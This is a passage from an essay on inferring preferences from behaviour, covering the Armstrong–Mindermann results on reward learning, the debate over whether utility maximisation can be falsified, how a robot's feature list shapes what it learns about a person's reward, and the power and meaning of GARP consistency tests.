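The shopper might value milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, and irrationally move each bid by €10 towards the number they have just heard. Or they might enjoy naming a price close to that number, in which case moving the bid is not a mistake. They might instead value dark chocolate at €40 and milk at €30, but be misled by the pleasant word "sweet" and the unpleasant word "sour", or the words might change how much they enjoy the chocolate. Combining the three explanations of the difference between the chocolates with the two explanations of the effect of the number gives six accounts that predict identical bids. None is absurd, but they differ on which chocolate to buy for this person.

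If the six accounts are equally likely, an observer who knows every bid still lacks log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. Gorman and Armstrong write this generally as H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A planner and reward together determine the policy, so an observer who is certain of the pair is also certain of the policy. But an observer who knows only the policy remains uncertain about the pair whenever several pairs they consider possible lead to that policy. This uncertainty remains whether or not the sensible pair has the shortest program.

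An experimenter could let the shopper choose the number. Someone who enjoys naming nearby prices might choose 0 to enjoy making a low bid. Someone who knows that the number biases them might choose the price they would have bid anyway. If the shopper chose that price, an observer could still explain the choice by adding a reward for choosing such numbers. That explanation seems contrived to people who assume that shoppers want to keep their money and would rather not be biased. An observer who doesn't assume this has less reason to reject it.

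### Evidence from evolution and psychology

A theory of how human planners evolved might indicate which mistakes to expect, since some biases may be efficient ways of using limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such a theory would be extremely difficult to apply in practice. It would also have to assume that people's goals are roughly the same as what evolution selects for, which they reject. People who use contraception, for example, are not failing in an attempt to have as many children as possible.

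A more direct approach is to look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has two particular cards, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call in this hand. If an observer could see that Alice decided by estimating her chances from the cards and calling when they were good, it would seem clear that she wanted the money.

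The observer would still have to know what the parts of the procedure meant. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, the parts have labels, such as one for the estimated probability of winning, but a brain has no labels. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply.

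This reply is right about behaviour, but the word "normative" covers two kinds of information. One is factual, such as whether Alice's brain was processing the cards or Bob's manner. We might learn this from neuroscience, even though we can't learn it from her policy. The other is partly a matter of judgement, such as whether her wish to flatter Bob is one of her values or a lapse that she would want a helper to ignore. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems show that we can't learn either from behaviour, but not how much of the missing information is factual.

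### Agreement about other people's mistakes

People constantly infer what others want and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, because their theorems apply to human observers as well as to machines. One such assumption, from Gorman and Armstrong, is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. These assumptions seem too obvious to state, but Gorman and Armstrong think that writing out a full list by hand would be prohibitively difficult.

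People do not always agree on how to explain behaviour or on which choices are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The Allais paradox is a choice between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. In a 1974 study of the paradox, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If an observer relied on people's judgements of their own mistakes, the result could depend on who was asked and what that person had just heard.

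An assumption that people share can still be enough to get useful results. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win. This let them infer from the direction of the serves what the players believed about their chances, and they concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' poor choices. The assumption does not hold for every athlete, though almost anyone would accept it. In 1919 several Chicago White Sox players took money to lose baseball's World Series, and an observer who was sure that they wanted to win would have taken their deliberate misplays for mistakes.

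## Whether an observer can know what a person was choosing between

Armstrong and Mindermann gave their observer a complete list of the situations a person could be in and the actions open to them in each. Someone watching people in a shop or at a dinner party has to construct that list themselves. A guest who takes an orange from a tray may have been choosing between two fruits, or between good and bad manners, and the guest's choices may be consistent under one description but contradictory under the other. Economists encountered this problem while arguing about whether anyone can test the claim that people maximise utility.

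### "Everyone maximises something"

In 1981 the economist Lawrence Boland argued that no evidence could verify or refute this claim, and he restated the argument in *The Principles of Economics* (1992). In his wording, the economists' premise is "For all decision-makers there is something they maximize". Nobody can verify it because it covers all decision-makers, just as no number of white swans can verify "all swans are white", though one black swan would refute it. The premise can't be refuted either, because it says only that each person maximises something. It is like "there is a black swan somewhere", which one black swan would verify but no amount of fruitless searching could refute. A critic who claims to have found a person who maximises nothing would have to rule out infinitely many things the person might be maximising.

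Boland called the premise metaphysical, meaning that economists treat it as beyond question and then see how much behaviour they can explain with it. He did not conclude that it is true, nor did he consider it a tautology like "I am here or I am not here", because it could be false.

Bruce Caldwell, a historian of economic thought, agreed in 1983 that nobody can refute the premise, but for different reasons. *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999) sets them out. Caldwell objected that the premise leaves open what people maximise, so economists might as well assume that everyone maximises "glitch" when nobody knows what glitch is. He added that any test of the revealed preference axioms assumes that the person's preferences and information stayed the same, so choices that contradict the axioms might show only that one of these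 had changed.

Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, showed that the argument from logical form is mistaken. If someone strictly prefers tea to coffee, but finds coffee at least as good as cocoa and cocoa at least as good as tea, no utility function fits these preferences. A critic who finds a circle like this can rule out all the infinitely many candidate functions without checking each one.

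Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017) proved a general version of this result in *General revealed preference theory*. Their theorem covers any theory that would consist entirely of "for all" statements if its hidden parts were visible. Every such theory has an equivalent test that is also made up of "for all" statements but mentions only what an observer can see. The theory of maximisation qualifies because, if economists could see a person's ranking, it would consist only of statements such as that the ranking is transitive for all triples of options. Its test is the strong axiom of revealed preference. Some theories have no such test. An example is the theory that every man in an infinite population can be matched with exactly one woman, when nobody can see who is matched with whom. Even if the matches were visible, this theory would still contain a "there is" statement, and no finite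 set of observations could refute it.

Whether a claim can be refuted also depends on the order of its words. Mongin discusses an example from Herbert Simon in which a theorist claims that there is a number k for which y = kx on every occasion. Two measurements can refute this. If the theorist claims only that on every occasion there is a number k for which y = kx, nobody can refute it as long as x isn't zero, because k can always be y/x. "Everyone maximises something" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that each person must maximise the same thing throughout, which a circle of preferences would refute, or that they may maximise something new each time, which nothing would refute.

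Boland replied that he had been writing about how economists use the premise. If a critic shows that one function violates an axiom, a defender can always assert that the person is maximising some other function which does not. This may be a fair description of how some economists argue. But a circle rules out every function of the options as the observer recorded them, so the defender must also change the list of options or let the person's tastes change. Boland himself accepts in a note that a fuller statement of the premise, such as one which says that preferences are transitive, may be refutable. Boylan and O'Gorman (1987), in *The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*, rejected both Boland's argument from logical form and Mongin's claim that the premise is falsifiable.

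### Stew in the cold, salad in the heat

Dasgupta and colleagues also thought Boland's reason was wrong. Their counterexample is the claim that everyone raised in an ordinary environment inhaled, during their first year, some pollutant that makes people completely bald by 25. The claim contains both an "everyone" and a "some", but any 26-year-old with hair who was raised in an ordinary environment refutes it.

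They also rejected the complaint about glitch, because they could define a maximiser without saying what is maximised. In their definition, a decision-maker has a set of options, a collection of menus they might face, and one choice from each menu. The decision-maker is a maximiser if a single ranking of all the options puts the choice from each menu at the top of that menu. Someone who takes an apple when offered an apple or an orange, but takes the orange when a pear is also offered, has no such ranking, whether by pleasure, prestige or glitch.

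An observer could try to refute the claim by picking a person, recording the menus they choose from, and looking for a contradiction in their choices. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that recording the menus is the difficult step.

In the first example, a diner chooses beef stew over rice salad on cold days and rice salad over beef stew on hot days. An observer who records only the food sees the diner make different choices from the same menu, and no ranking of stew and salad can fit those choices. If the observer also records the weather, there are four options instead of two, one for each dish in each kind of weather, and the cold-day and hot-day menus share none of them. Any ranking then fits if it puts stew above salad in the cold and salad above stew in the heat.

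Another example, adapted from the economist Amartya Sen, involves a guest at a party who takes an apple when the tray holds several apples, several oranges and several pears, but takes an orange when it holds several oranges and only one apple. If an observer describes the options only as an apple, an orange and a pear, the guest's choices are inconsistent. But taking the last apple is rude, so the observer can treat it as a separate option. The choices then fit a ranking with one of several apples first, followed by an orange, a pear and the last apple.

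Any option has endless features that might matter to someone, such as the music in the room, who is watching, or what they ate yesterday. The observer cannot see which of these the person takes into account. If the person's choices seem contradictory, the observer may have described the options correctly, in which case the person is not a maximiser. But the observer may also have described them wrongly, and the choices could then be either consistent or inconsistent under the right description. The observer cannot find out by trying every description, because there are infinitely many.

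A consistent record of choices is open to the same doubt, and a shopping example shows both effects. Suppose a shopper buys fruit to impress guests, and so cares about which fruit is more expensive that day, not whether it is an apple or a pear. The table describes two possible records of this shopper's purchases.

| | Monday | Tuesday | As apples and pears | As cheap and dear fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
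| Record A | Apples 1, pears 2: buys 2 apples and 4 pears | Apples 2, pears 1: buys 4 apples and 2 pears | Contradictory | Consistent |
| Record B | Apples 1, pears 2: buys 6 apples and 1 pear | Apples 3, pears 1: buys 3 apples and 1 pear | Consistent | Contradictory |

Record A is the familiar pair of purchases that violates the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) if the goods are apples and pears. If the goods are instead described as the cheaper fruit and the more expensive fruit, the shopper made the same purchase on both days, buying two of the cheaper fruit at 1 each and four of the more expensive fruit at 2 each.

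Record B satisfies GARP if the goods are apples and pears, because the 10 the shopper spent on Tuesday would not have covered Monday's bundle, which would have cost 19. The result changes if the goods are the cheaper fruit and the more expensive fruit. On Monday the shopper bought six of the cheaper and one of the more expensive for 8, when one of the cheaper and three of the more expensive would have cost 7. On Tuesday they bought the second bundle for 10, when the first would have cost 9. Each bundle is therefore revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. If the shopper cares only about which fruit is more expensive, their choices are inconsistent, and an economist who counts apples and pears will not detect it.

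Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that observers cannot verify or falsify utility maximisation by watching choices in an environment they do not control, even if they see every choice a person makes. Boland had thought the claim unverifiable because there are too many people to check, but Dasgupta and colleagues' argument does not need that reason, since it applies even to a single person.

### Moves in a game

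The gap between what an observer sees someone choose and what that person cares about is widest in games, where the result also depends on other people's moves. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example with two players, here called Ann and Ben. Ann picks a row and Ben picks a column. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben plays X | Ben plays Y | Ben plays Z |
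|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays a | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Ann plays b | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ann plays c | 0, 0 | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |

Ann never does better with c than with b, and sometimes does worse, so Ben expects her not to play c. He therefore loses nothing by playing Z, which pays him 1 if she plays b. Ann anticipates this and plays a, for a payoff of 2. If b is no longer available, Ben can gain only by playing Y, which pays him 10 if Ann plays c. Ann expects him to play Y, so she plays c, for a payoff of 1.

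Ann has chosen a over c and then c over a. No ranking of her moves fits both choices, although she was trying to get the highest payoff both times. The contradiction disappears if the observer lists what each move would have led to, given what Ben did. The first time, a was worth 2 to her and c was worth 0. The second time, a was worth 0 and c was worth 1. Game theorists accept such reversals without calling the player irrational, so Dasgupta and colleagues argue that large parts of the theory of rational choice do not require people's observable choices to be consistent.

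### When tastes change

Even an observer with the right list of options may find a contradiction if the person's tastes have changed. Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, made this his main objection to Samuelson in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*. He accepted that someone who spends an hour at a concert instead of a film ranks the concert higher at that moment, but he saw no reason to assume that the ranking would be the same the next day. Following Ludwig von Mises, he distinguished consistency (having a transitive ranking) from constancy (keeping the same ranking over time). Changing one's mind is not irrational, although inconsistency might be called so.

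The distinction is sound, and it means that a GARP violation across several weeks of shopping does not prove irrationality. But if tastes may change in any way at any time, every purchase can have its own utility function, and the theory becomes as irrefutable as the claim that on every occasion there is some k for which y = kx. Rothbard would not have objected to this, because he thought that the basic axioms of economics are known to be true and need no testing. It is a greater problem for economists who want to predict later purchases from earlier ones.

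Caldwell had likewise treated changing preferences as a way for the maximisation hypothesis to survive a failed test. Dasgupta and colleagues disagreed, because they defined a maximiser as someone who applies a single ranking to every menu. By that definition, a person whose tastes change is not a maximiser, and their contradictory choices are counterexamples if the observer has identified the options correctly. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a defender can include the date in the description of each option. Stew on Monday and stew on Tuesday are then different options, and the contradiction disappears, as it did with the weather.

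Some changes of taste follow a rule, and an observer can test for them. Day (1986), in *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, considered people whose preferences depend on what they have already experienced. When prices are also adjusting, these people's choices can cycle even though each choice is rational. Day offers this as an explanation of both the ordinary wish for variety and addictive binges.

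Another approach is to find the smallest differences in taste, between people and over time, that would rationalise the observed choices. Abi Adams (2013) developed a procedure for this in an Oxford doctoral thesis and applied it to tobacco.

Record A illustrates such a calculation. Suppose that the goods really are apples and pears, and that the shopper liked apples more on Tuesday than on Monday, by an amount worth s in money per apple. This acts like a discount, lowering the effective price of an apple on Tuesday from 2 to 2 − s. Tuesday's bundle of 4 apples and 2 pears then has an effective cost of 10 − 4s, and Monday's bundle of 2 apples and 4 pears has an effective cost of 8 − 2s. Monday's bundle costs more once s exceeds 1, so the contradiction disappears if an apple was worth a little over 1 more to the shopper on Tuesday than on Monday, which is about half its price in the shop.

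This number measures how much the shopper's tastes would have had to change to explain the choices, but it doesn't show whether they did change. A shift of that size would be easy to believe after a year of health warnings about pears, but harder if it happened overnight.

### How many descriptions to allow

Researchers could try to address this problem by studying choices in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the menus, instead of in shops. Dasgupta and colleagues grant that an observer could show that a person's choices are inconsistent by controlling every conceivable feature of the environment and knowing that they had done so. But they doubt that anyone could carry out such an experiment, or even describe one coherently.

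Real experiments are less ambitious. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), 138 people chose from 50 menus of consumer goods and could choose more than one item from each, so that indifference between items would not look like inconsistency. Most participants came close to maximising utility, and most were indifferent between at least some of the goods.

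But fixing the menu does not fix everything a participant might care about. By the fiftieth menu, some people may be tired or want a change. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) report that many experiments on risky choices have found people choosing differently when they meet the same problem again. They list six common explanations, including noisy maximisation, context-dependent preferences, imprecise or incomplete preferences, and the cost of acquiring information. Even so, demanding total control seems too strict. An experimenter who keeps the room, the goods and the company the same has ruled out most of the features that could plausibly have made a difference, so a defence that relies on a trivial one, such as the colour of the carpet, is weak.

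In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that two options count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He imagined a man, Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if offered only home or the mountains, Maurice goes to the mountains, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences form a circle unless staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome. By Broome's rule, they are consistent only if it is rational to care about this kind of cowardice.

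Under this rule, the diner may distinguish stew in the cold from stew in the heat, and the guest may distinguish the last apple from one of several, but a shopper cannot justify reversing their choices by the colour of the carpet. Some choices therefore still count as contradictory, and the claim that people are consistent can be shown to be false. However, an observer has to decide what it is rational to care about before testing whether someone is rational, and choices alone cannot settle that. This decision is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann thought unavoidable. The rule also suits some purposes better than others. A guest who superstitiously refuses the thirteenth piece of fruit may fail the test of rationality, but a host who wants to please them still needs to know about the superstition.

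Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty is a case of the Duhem–Quine thesis, which holds that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself because they always rely on further assumptions about the conditions of the test. Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, called these auxiliary assumptions and argued that test results carry less weight if the assumptions are false. Revealed preference tests need fewer of them than the older statistical tests did. As Adams points out, economists who used the older tests also had to assume a particular formula for demand, so they could always blame a failure on the formula. But a revealed preference test still relies on a list of the options the person had.

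If this problem occurs throughout science, it cannot by itself show that maximisation is less testable than other scientific theories. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but that planet did not exist.

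An economist can check a redescription in the same way. If the diner's choices depend on the weather, the diner should order stew on a cold day in July and salad on a warm day in January. If they don't, the weather doesn't explain their choices. An economist who commits to one description before watching the next meal makes a claim that can turn out to be false, although Dasgupta and colleagues are right that no observation can refute the claim that the diner is consistent under some description.

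### Features missing from a robot's list

The designer of a robot usually has to commit to a description in advance. Many methods of learning a reward function from people describe each path the robot could take by a list of features, and assume that the person's reward is a weighted sum of them:

**reward of a path = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ**

Each φ measures one feature along the path, such as the distance from a laptop, and each w is the weight the person gives that feature. The robot estimates the weights from the person's choices or demonstrations. It cannot estimate a weight for a feature the designer left out.

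For example, suppose a robot can carry a mug of coffee along either of two paths. One passes 20 cm from a laptop and 80 cm from the owner, and the other 60 cm from the laptop and 30 cm from the owner. The owner picks the first because they do not want hot coffee near their face. If the list includes the distance from the laptop but not the distance from the owner, the robot will conclude that the owner likes coffee close to the laptop. If the two distances vary independently over many choices, the owner will seem to choose partly at random, as the diner does to an observer who ignores the weather.

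A robot can also be wrong about which options a person could choose from. The standard economic approach, as Rubinstein and Salant describe it, assumes that people correctly identify their options. But a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts may not have seen the cheaper pack on the shelf below, and a robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like paying more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) opens with a similar supermarket example, sorts such errors into classes, and finds that some do much more harm than others. In the most extreme case, the robot's list of options is so wrong that the person's choice looks like the worst possible one for their true reward, and the robot moves strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants.

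*I Know What You Meant* (2020) has a similar case, in which a person shows a robot how to carry a cup. An inexperienced user may be unable to keep the cup upright. If the robot assumes they could have, it infers that they wanted to spill the drink. It infers this however much noise it allows for in the person's behaviour, unless it assumes the behaviour is completely random.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu studied a milder problem, in which a feature is on the list but the person neglected it while teaching. They simulated a robot arm carrying a coffee cup past a person and a laptop, or a utensil past a person and a stove, and gave it ten demonstrations. The robot sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they taught poorly and those irrelevant to the task. It detects poor teaching from how the features vary across the demonstrations. But a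 person who lets the cup pass an apple at varying distances may not care about the apple, or may have been too busy watching the laptop. To separate these cases, the robot relies on a language model's judgement of which features matter for the task, which is an assumption from outside the person's behaviour.

The robot then keeps its estimates for the well-taught features and discards the rest. It offers the person pairs of paths that differ in the neglected features, asks which they prefer, and can tell them what to pay attention to. In simulations, starting from the corrected estimates gave results up to 30.8% better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the correction and the explanations each significantly improved the reward the robot recovered, and each made the other more effective.

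The method starts from a list of candidate features, so it would never prompt a question about something the designer had not thought of. Merker and colleagues mention other methods in which a robot flags behaviour that its model does not explain well. Such a flag could alert the designer to a gap in the list, but not necessarily to what is missing. The robot might flag the behaviour of an owner who keeps steering the cup around a sleeping dog, but it might also flag that of an owner with an unsteady hand.

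## Whether passing a consistency test shows that a person maximises utility

Even if an observer has the right list of options, a person's choices might satisfy the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) because no available choices could have violated it. Suppose a shopper has 10 to spend on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, prices stay the same, and the shopper spends everything both times. The shopper could not have afforded Tuesday's purchase on Monday, so the two purchases cannot violate GARP. Someone who chose goods at random would also pass, so the test has no power here to detect someone who is not maximising utility.

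### How often random choices pass

To measure power, economists need a model of someone who does not maximise, and there is no obvious one. Crawford and De Rock report that the most popular method is still the one Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987. Bronars imagined a shopper who is equally likely to choose any bundle that uses up the budget. The economist keeps the prices and budgets from the real record, has a computer draw many sets of random purchases, and counts how many sets violate GARP.

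Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2 on Monday, the prices swap on Tuesday, and a shopper spends 10 on the two each day. The purchases contradict each other if each day's bundle would have cost less than 10 on the other day. This happens if the shopper spends less than a third of Monday's money on apples and less than a third of Tuesday's money on pears. A random shopper does each of these a third of the time, so they do both one time in nine and pass the test the other eight times, or 89% of the time.

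Crawford and Tian made the same calculation for another pair of budgets and found that about 82% of the possible choices satisfy GARP. When they added a third good, the share rose to about 95%.

### Why more goods make the test easier to pass

Random choices produce fewer contradictions when there are more goods. Suppose the shop also sells plums, which cost 1 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, like the apples. Monday's bundle is then cheaper on Tuesday only if the shopper spent more than two thirds of the money on pears, the one fruit whose price fell. If every way of dividing the money among the three fruits is equally likely, the chance of this is one in nine, compared with one in three without plums. Tuesday's bundle would have been cheaper on Monday if the shopper spent less than a third on pears, which has a chance of five in nine. A contradiction requires both, which happens about 6% of the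 time, so a random shopper now passes about 94% of the time.

With 24 goods, the effect is much stronger. Suppose that half the prices double on Tuesday and the rest halve. The shopper's purchases contradict each other only if the shopper spends more than two thirds of Monday's money on the twelve goods that are about to become cheaper, and less than a third of Tuesday's money on the same twelve. Someone who divides money at random among 24 goods usually spends about half of it on any given twelve. Each day's condition is therefore met only about 5% of the time, and the purchases contradict each other about once in 430 attempts. Crawford and Tian compare this to tossing many coins, where about half usually land heads because there are far more ways to get a balanced result than an extreme one.

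Their general proof relies on the fact that every circle of revealed preferences includes at least one step like this, where the shopper could afford the rejected bundle even though prices, relative to the budget and averaged over all the goods, were higher than when the shopper bought it. The bundle must therefore contain unusually large amounts of the goods that happened to be cheaper when the shopper rejected it. For a fixed number of purchases, the chance of this falls exponentially as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying without becoming extreme. Not every extra good makes the test easier to pass. If plums had cost the same on both days, the random shopper's chance of passing would have stayed at 89%.

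Crawford and Tian also ran simulations using the amount of price variation found in the grocery purchases of 2,100 Denver households between 1993 and 1995. With ten purchases, more than 90% of possible choices satisfied GARP once there were nine goods, and 99.96% did with 24 goods. More purchases made the test only slightly harder to pass. With 50 purchases, the share still reached 95% by 20 goods.

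These figures treat every way of dividing the money as equally likely, so they don't give the chance that a real person who doesn't maximise would pass. Someone who spent all their money on one randomly chosen good each week, for example, could contradict themselves more often. But a pass on ten purchases of 24 goods is almost no evidence against the random shopper these figures assume, who would nearly always pass too.

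One way to allow for this is to subtract the share of possible choices that pass from the share of real people who pass, a measure that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991. If 95% of shoppers pass a test that 95% of possible choices would pass, the result is zero. This measures how well the theory does for a group but doesn't show which shoppers maximise utility.

### Grouping goods, and goods nobody recorded

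Economists can restore much of the test's power by assuming that preferences are separable, meaning that goods fall into groups and a person's ranking of bundles within one group doesn't depend on what they have from the others. The purchases must then satisfy GARP within each group as well as overall, and a test on a few goods is harder to pass. Crawford and Tian divided their 24 goods into three groups of eight, and the share of possible choices that passed fell from 99.96% to at most 73%. With six groups of four, it fell to at most 7%. Under the stronger assumption that total utility is the sum of the utilities from each group, the share was 66% with three groups and 0.5% with six.

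When economists test choices within groups of goods, a person can fail either because they don't maximise utility or because the goods are grouped wrongly. Suppose an economist puts strawberries with the fruit and cream with the dairy products. A shopper who prefers strawberries to plums only when there is cream in the fridge may make inconsistent choices within the fruit group, even though they rank complete baskets consistently. The economist would have to decide whether to reject the grouping or the assumption that the shopper maximises utility.

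Any test on part of a person's spending needs some assumption of this kind. Crawford and De Rock describe a result that Hal Varian proved in 1988. If a record leaves out every price or every quantity for even one good, the missing numbers can always be filled in so that the purchases pass. The shopper who bought 2 apples and 4 pears, then 4 apples and 2 pears once the prices of 1 and 2 had swapped, violated GARP. But suppose the shopper also bought three loaves of bread on the second day and none on the first, and that bread cost 1 on both days. At the first day's prices, the second day's shopping would then have cost 11, more than the 10 the shopper spent on the first day, so the purchases would no longer violate GARP.

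No shop's records include everything its customers spend money on, so a failed test is evidence against maximising only if we assume that the missing goods would not explain the failure. The problem is milder when the data include the goods but lack some of the numbers. Surveys, for example, often record a good's price only when someone buys it, and Crawford and De Rock note that such data can still refute maximising.

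### Few people pass a demanding test

Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing the budgets themselves and using only two or three goods. In one such experiment, reported in *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), 154 people each made 50 choices. Each time, they divided a budget among three assets, and one of three events determined which one paid out. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP.

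The other 134 participants made choices that no increasing utility function over the three payouts can fit. This is strong evidence that they did not exactly maximise a fixed utility function, because they faced the same kind of choice each time and the experimenters knew the prices. It is not evidence that they chose at random, since fifty choices contain 1,225 pairs and a small slip in one pair is enough to fail the test.

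The 20 who passed GARP might not have maximised expected utility, which economists usually assume people do when facing risky choices. Maximising expected utility means weighting the utility of each payout by its probability. This is a stricter requirement than GARP, so a person can pass GARP without meeting it. When Dembo and colleagues treated the three events as equally likely, they found nobody whose choices fitted expected utility exactly.

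A theory that most people violate can still help to predict what they do. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) used the same 154 people, whose average consistency score (CCEI) was 0.87, to test a forecasting program that Amazon had trained on many kinds of time series. After further training on the choices of 50,000 simulated consumers, all of whom satisfied GARP, the program's errors fell by 31% for the participants' next choice and by 17–18% over their next 5 to 15 choices. The comparison does not show how much of this gain came from consistency, because the further training also gave the program many examples of consumers dividing a budget at different prices.

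### High scores as a measure of good decisions

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret a score below 1 much as Varian did, as a sign that the person spends more than necessary to reach their utility targets. Another interpretation is that people cannot tell similar bundles apart, in which case a shopper who chooses the slightly worse one is not being careless.

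Economists have not agreed on how high a score must be before they call someone an approximate maximiser. Most use 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. Varian suggested 0.95 but admitted that this was mainly for sentimental reasons.

In 2014 Syngjoo Choi and three co-authors argued that consistency could measure the quality of people's decisions. Decisions in ordinary life are difficult to judge because two people who choose differently may have different tastes, information or constraints. In an experiment, everyone faces known budgets, so an economist can look for contradictions in a person's choices without deciding what anyone ought to want. Choi and his co-authors found that people with higher consistency scores tended to be wealthier, even after they accounted for differences in constraints, preferences and beliefs. Later researchers have linked the scores to education, income and expensive borrowing.

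If the score measures a general ability to choose well, people who are consistent in an experiment should also be consistent elsewhere. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Each customer divided 100 tokens between two accounts 22 times. The exchange rates between tokens and cash varied, and each account had an even chance of being the one that paid out. The researchers also had monthly totals of the same customers' meat and vegetable purchases over two years.

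| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per person | 22 | 24 monthly totals |
| Average consistency score | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| People who satisfied GARP exactly | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Simulated random choosers who scored above 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |

The average consistency scores in the experiment and the supermarket were almost the same, and both were well above what Bronars's random shopper would get. But there was almost no correlation between a person's score in the experiment and their score in the supermarket. The result was the same with three other measures of inconsistency.

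The two settings differed in what people were choosing as well as where they chose it, so Chen and colleagues gave another 302 customers three tasks in the same format: the task with the two accounts, one about sharing money with a stranger, and one about buying ham and tomatoes. The correlations between the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Within the supermarket records, the correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 between food categories and from 0.11 to 0.19 between years.

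The main result may have been so close to zero partly because a person's supermarket score in one year barely predicts their score in other years, so it could hardly predict their behaviour in an experiment. Some of the noise may come from how the researchers had to measure prices. They treated all meat as one good and calculated its price from what each customer bought, so a customer who switched from pork to steak appeared to face a higher price for meat. But they found similar correlations when they used only pork and leafy vegetables.

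Customers' preferences between meat and vegetables also differed between spring and the autumn and winter months, and a person who wants more vegetables in spring can lose points without making any mistake. Experience seemed to matter too. People who shopped for these foods on ten more days a month had supermarket scores about 0.024 higher, and scores in the experiment rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second.

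Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills rather than one. Their results make it harder to interpret the consistency that Choi and his co-authors measured in an experiment as a general ability to choose well, though they don't refute the link found there between consistency and wealth. A high score supports only the narrower claim that someone's choices in that setting come close to fitting a single ranking. It can't show whether the ranking is a good one, because the careless shopper who always spends too much on apples, by their own standards, would score 1.

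### Testing a person against their own choices

In *Are consumers rational?* (2021), Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues criticised economists for usually presuming that a consumer maximises utility unless the data show otherwise. Their test instead starts from the assumption that a person ignores prices, and classifies them as an approximate maximiser only if there is strong evidence against that assumption.

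The test keeps each day's prices and total spending but shuffles the proportions in which the person bought the goods. For example, a shopper has 10 to spend each day. On Monday, when apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, they buy 5 apples and 2½ pears. On Tuesday the prices swap, and they buy 2½ apples and 5 pears. Each day they buy twice as much of the cheaper fruit, and the consistency score is 1. Swapping the two days' proportions gives 2 apples and 4 pears on Monday, and 4 apples and 2 pears on Tuesday. These are the same contradictory purchases as before, and they score only 0.8.

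If the shopper ignored prices, the actual order of the proportions would be no more likely than any other order. The economist therefore calculates the score for every order, or for a large random sample. If at most 5% of the shuffled records score at least as high as the real one, the economist rejects the idea that the shopper ignored prices, at the 5% significance level. In one example with nine purchases, the real record scored 0.984, and 2.49% of the 362,880 possible orders scored at least as high. The shopper would count as an approximate maximiser at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

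Chen and colleagues used this test on their 1,055 customers. At the 5% level, it classified 77% as approximate maximisers in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket. Customers classified as maximisers in the experiment were no more likely to be classified as maximisers in the supermarket (22.5%) than the rest were (23.1%). Cherchye and colleagues found a similar gap in other data. The test classified 82% of people as approximate maximisers when they divided money between themselves and another person, but only 30% of American households in scanner records of grocery purchases.

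Few supermarket customers qualified, even though their average score was as high as in the experiment and Bronars's random shopper rarely scored above 0.9. This is probably because the two methods use different random shoppers. Bronars's is equally likely to spend any share of the money on meat, from none to all of it. The shuffled records contain only the proportions that the customer really bought. If someone buys roughly the same mixture of meat and vegetables every month, most of the shuffled records will also score highly, so the real order will not score much higher.

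Failing to qualify is therefore not evidence that a person chooses at random. Nobody can qualify at the 5% level with fewer than four purchases. Three purchases, for example, have only six possible orders, so even a perfect record has a p-value of at least one in six. In simulations with two goods, Cherchye and colleagues detected 44% of people whose scores were at least 0.95 when each person made ten purchases, and practically all of them when each made twenty. The simulated prices varied widely, though, so a test with the same number of purchases may detect fewer people where prices are steadier.

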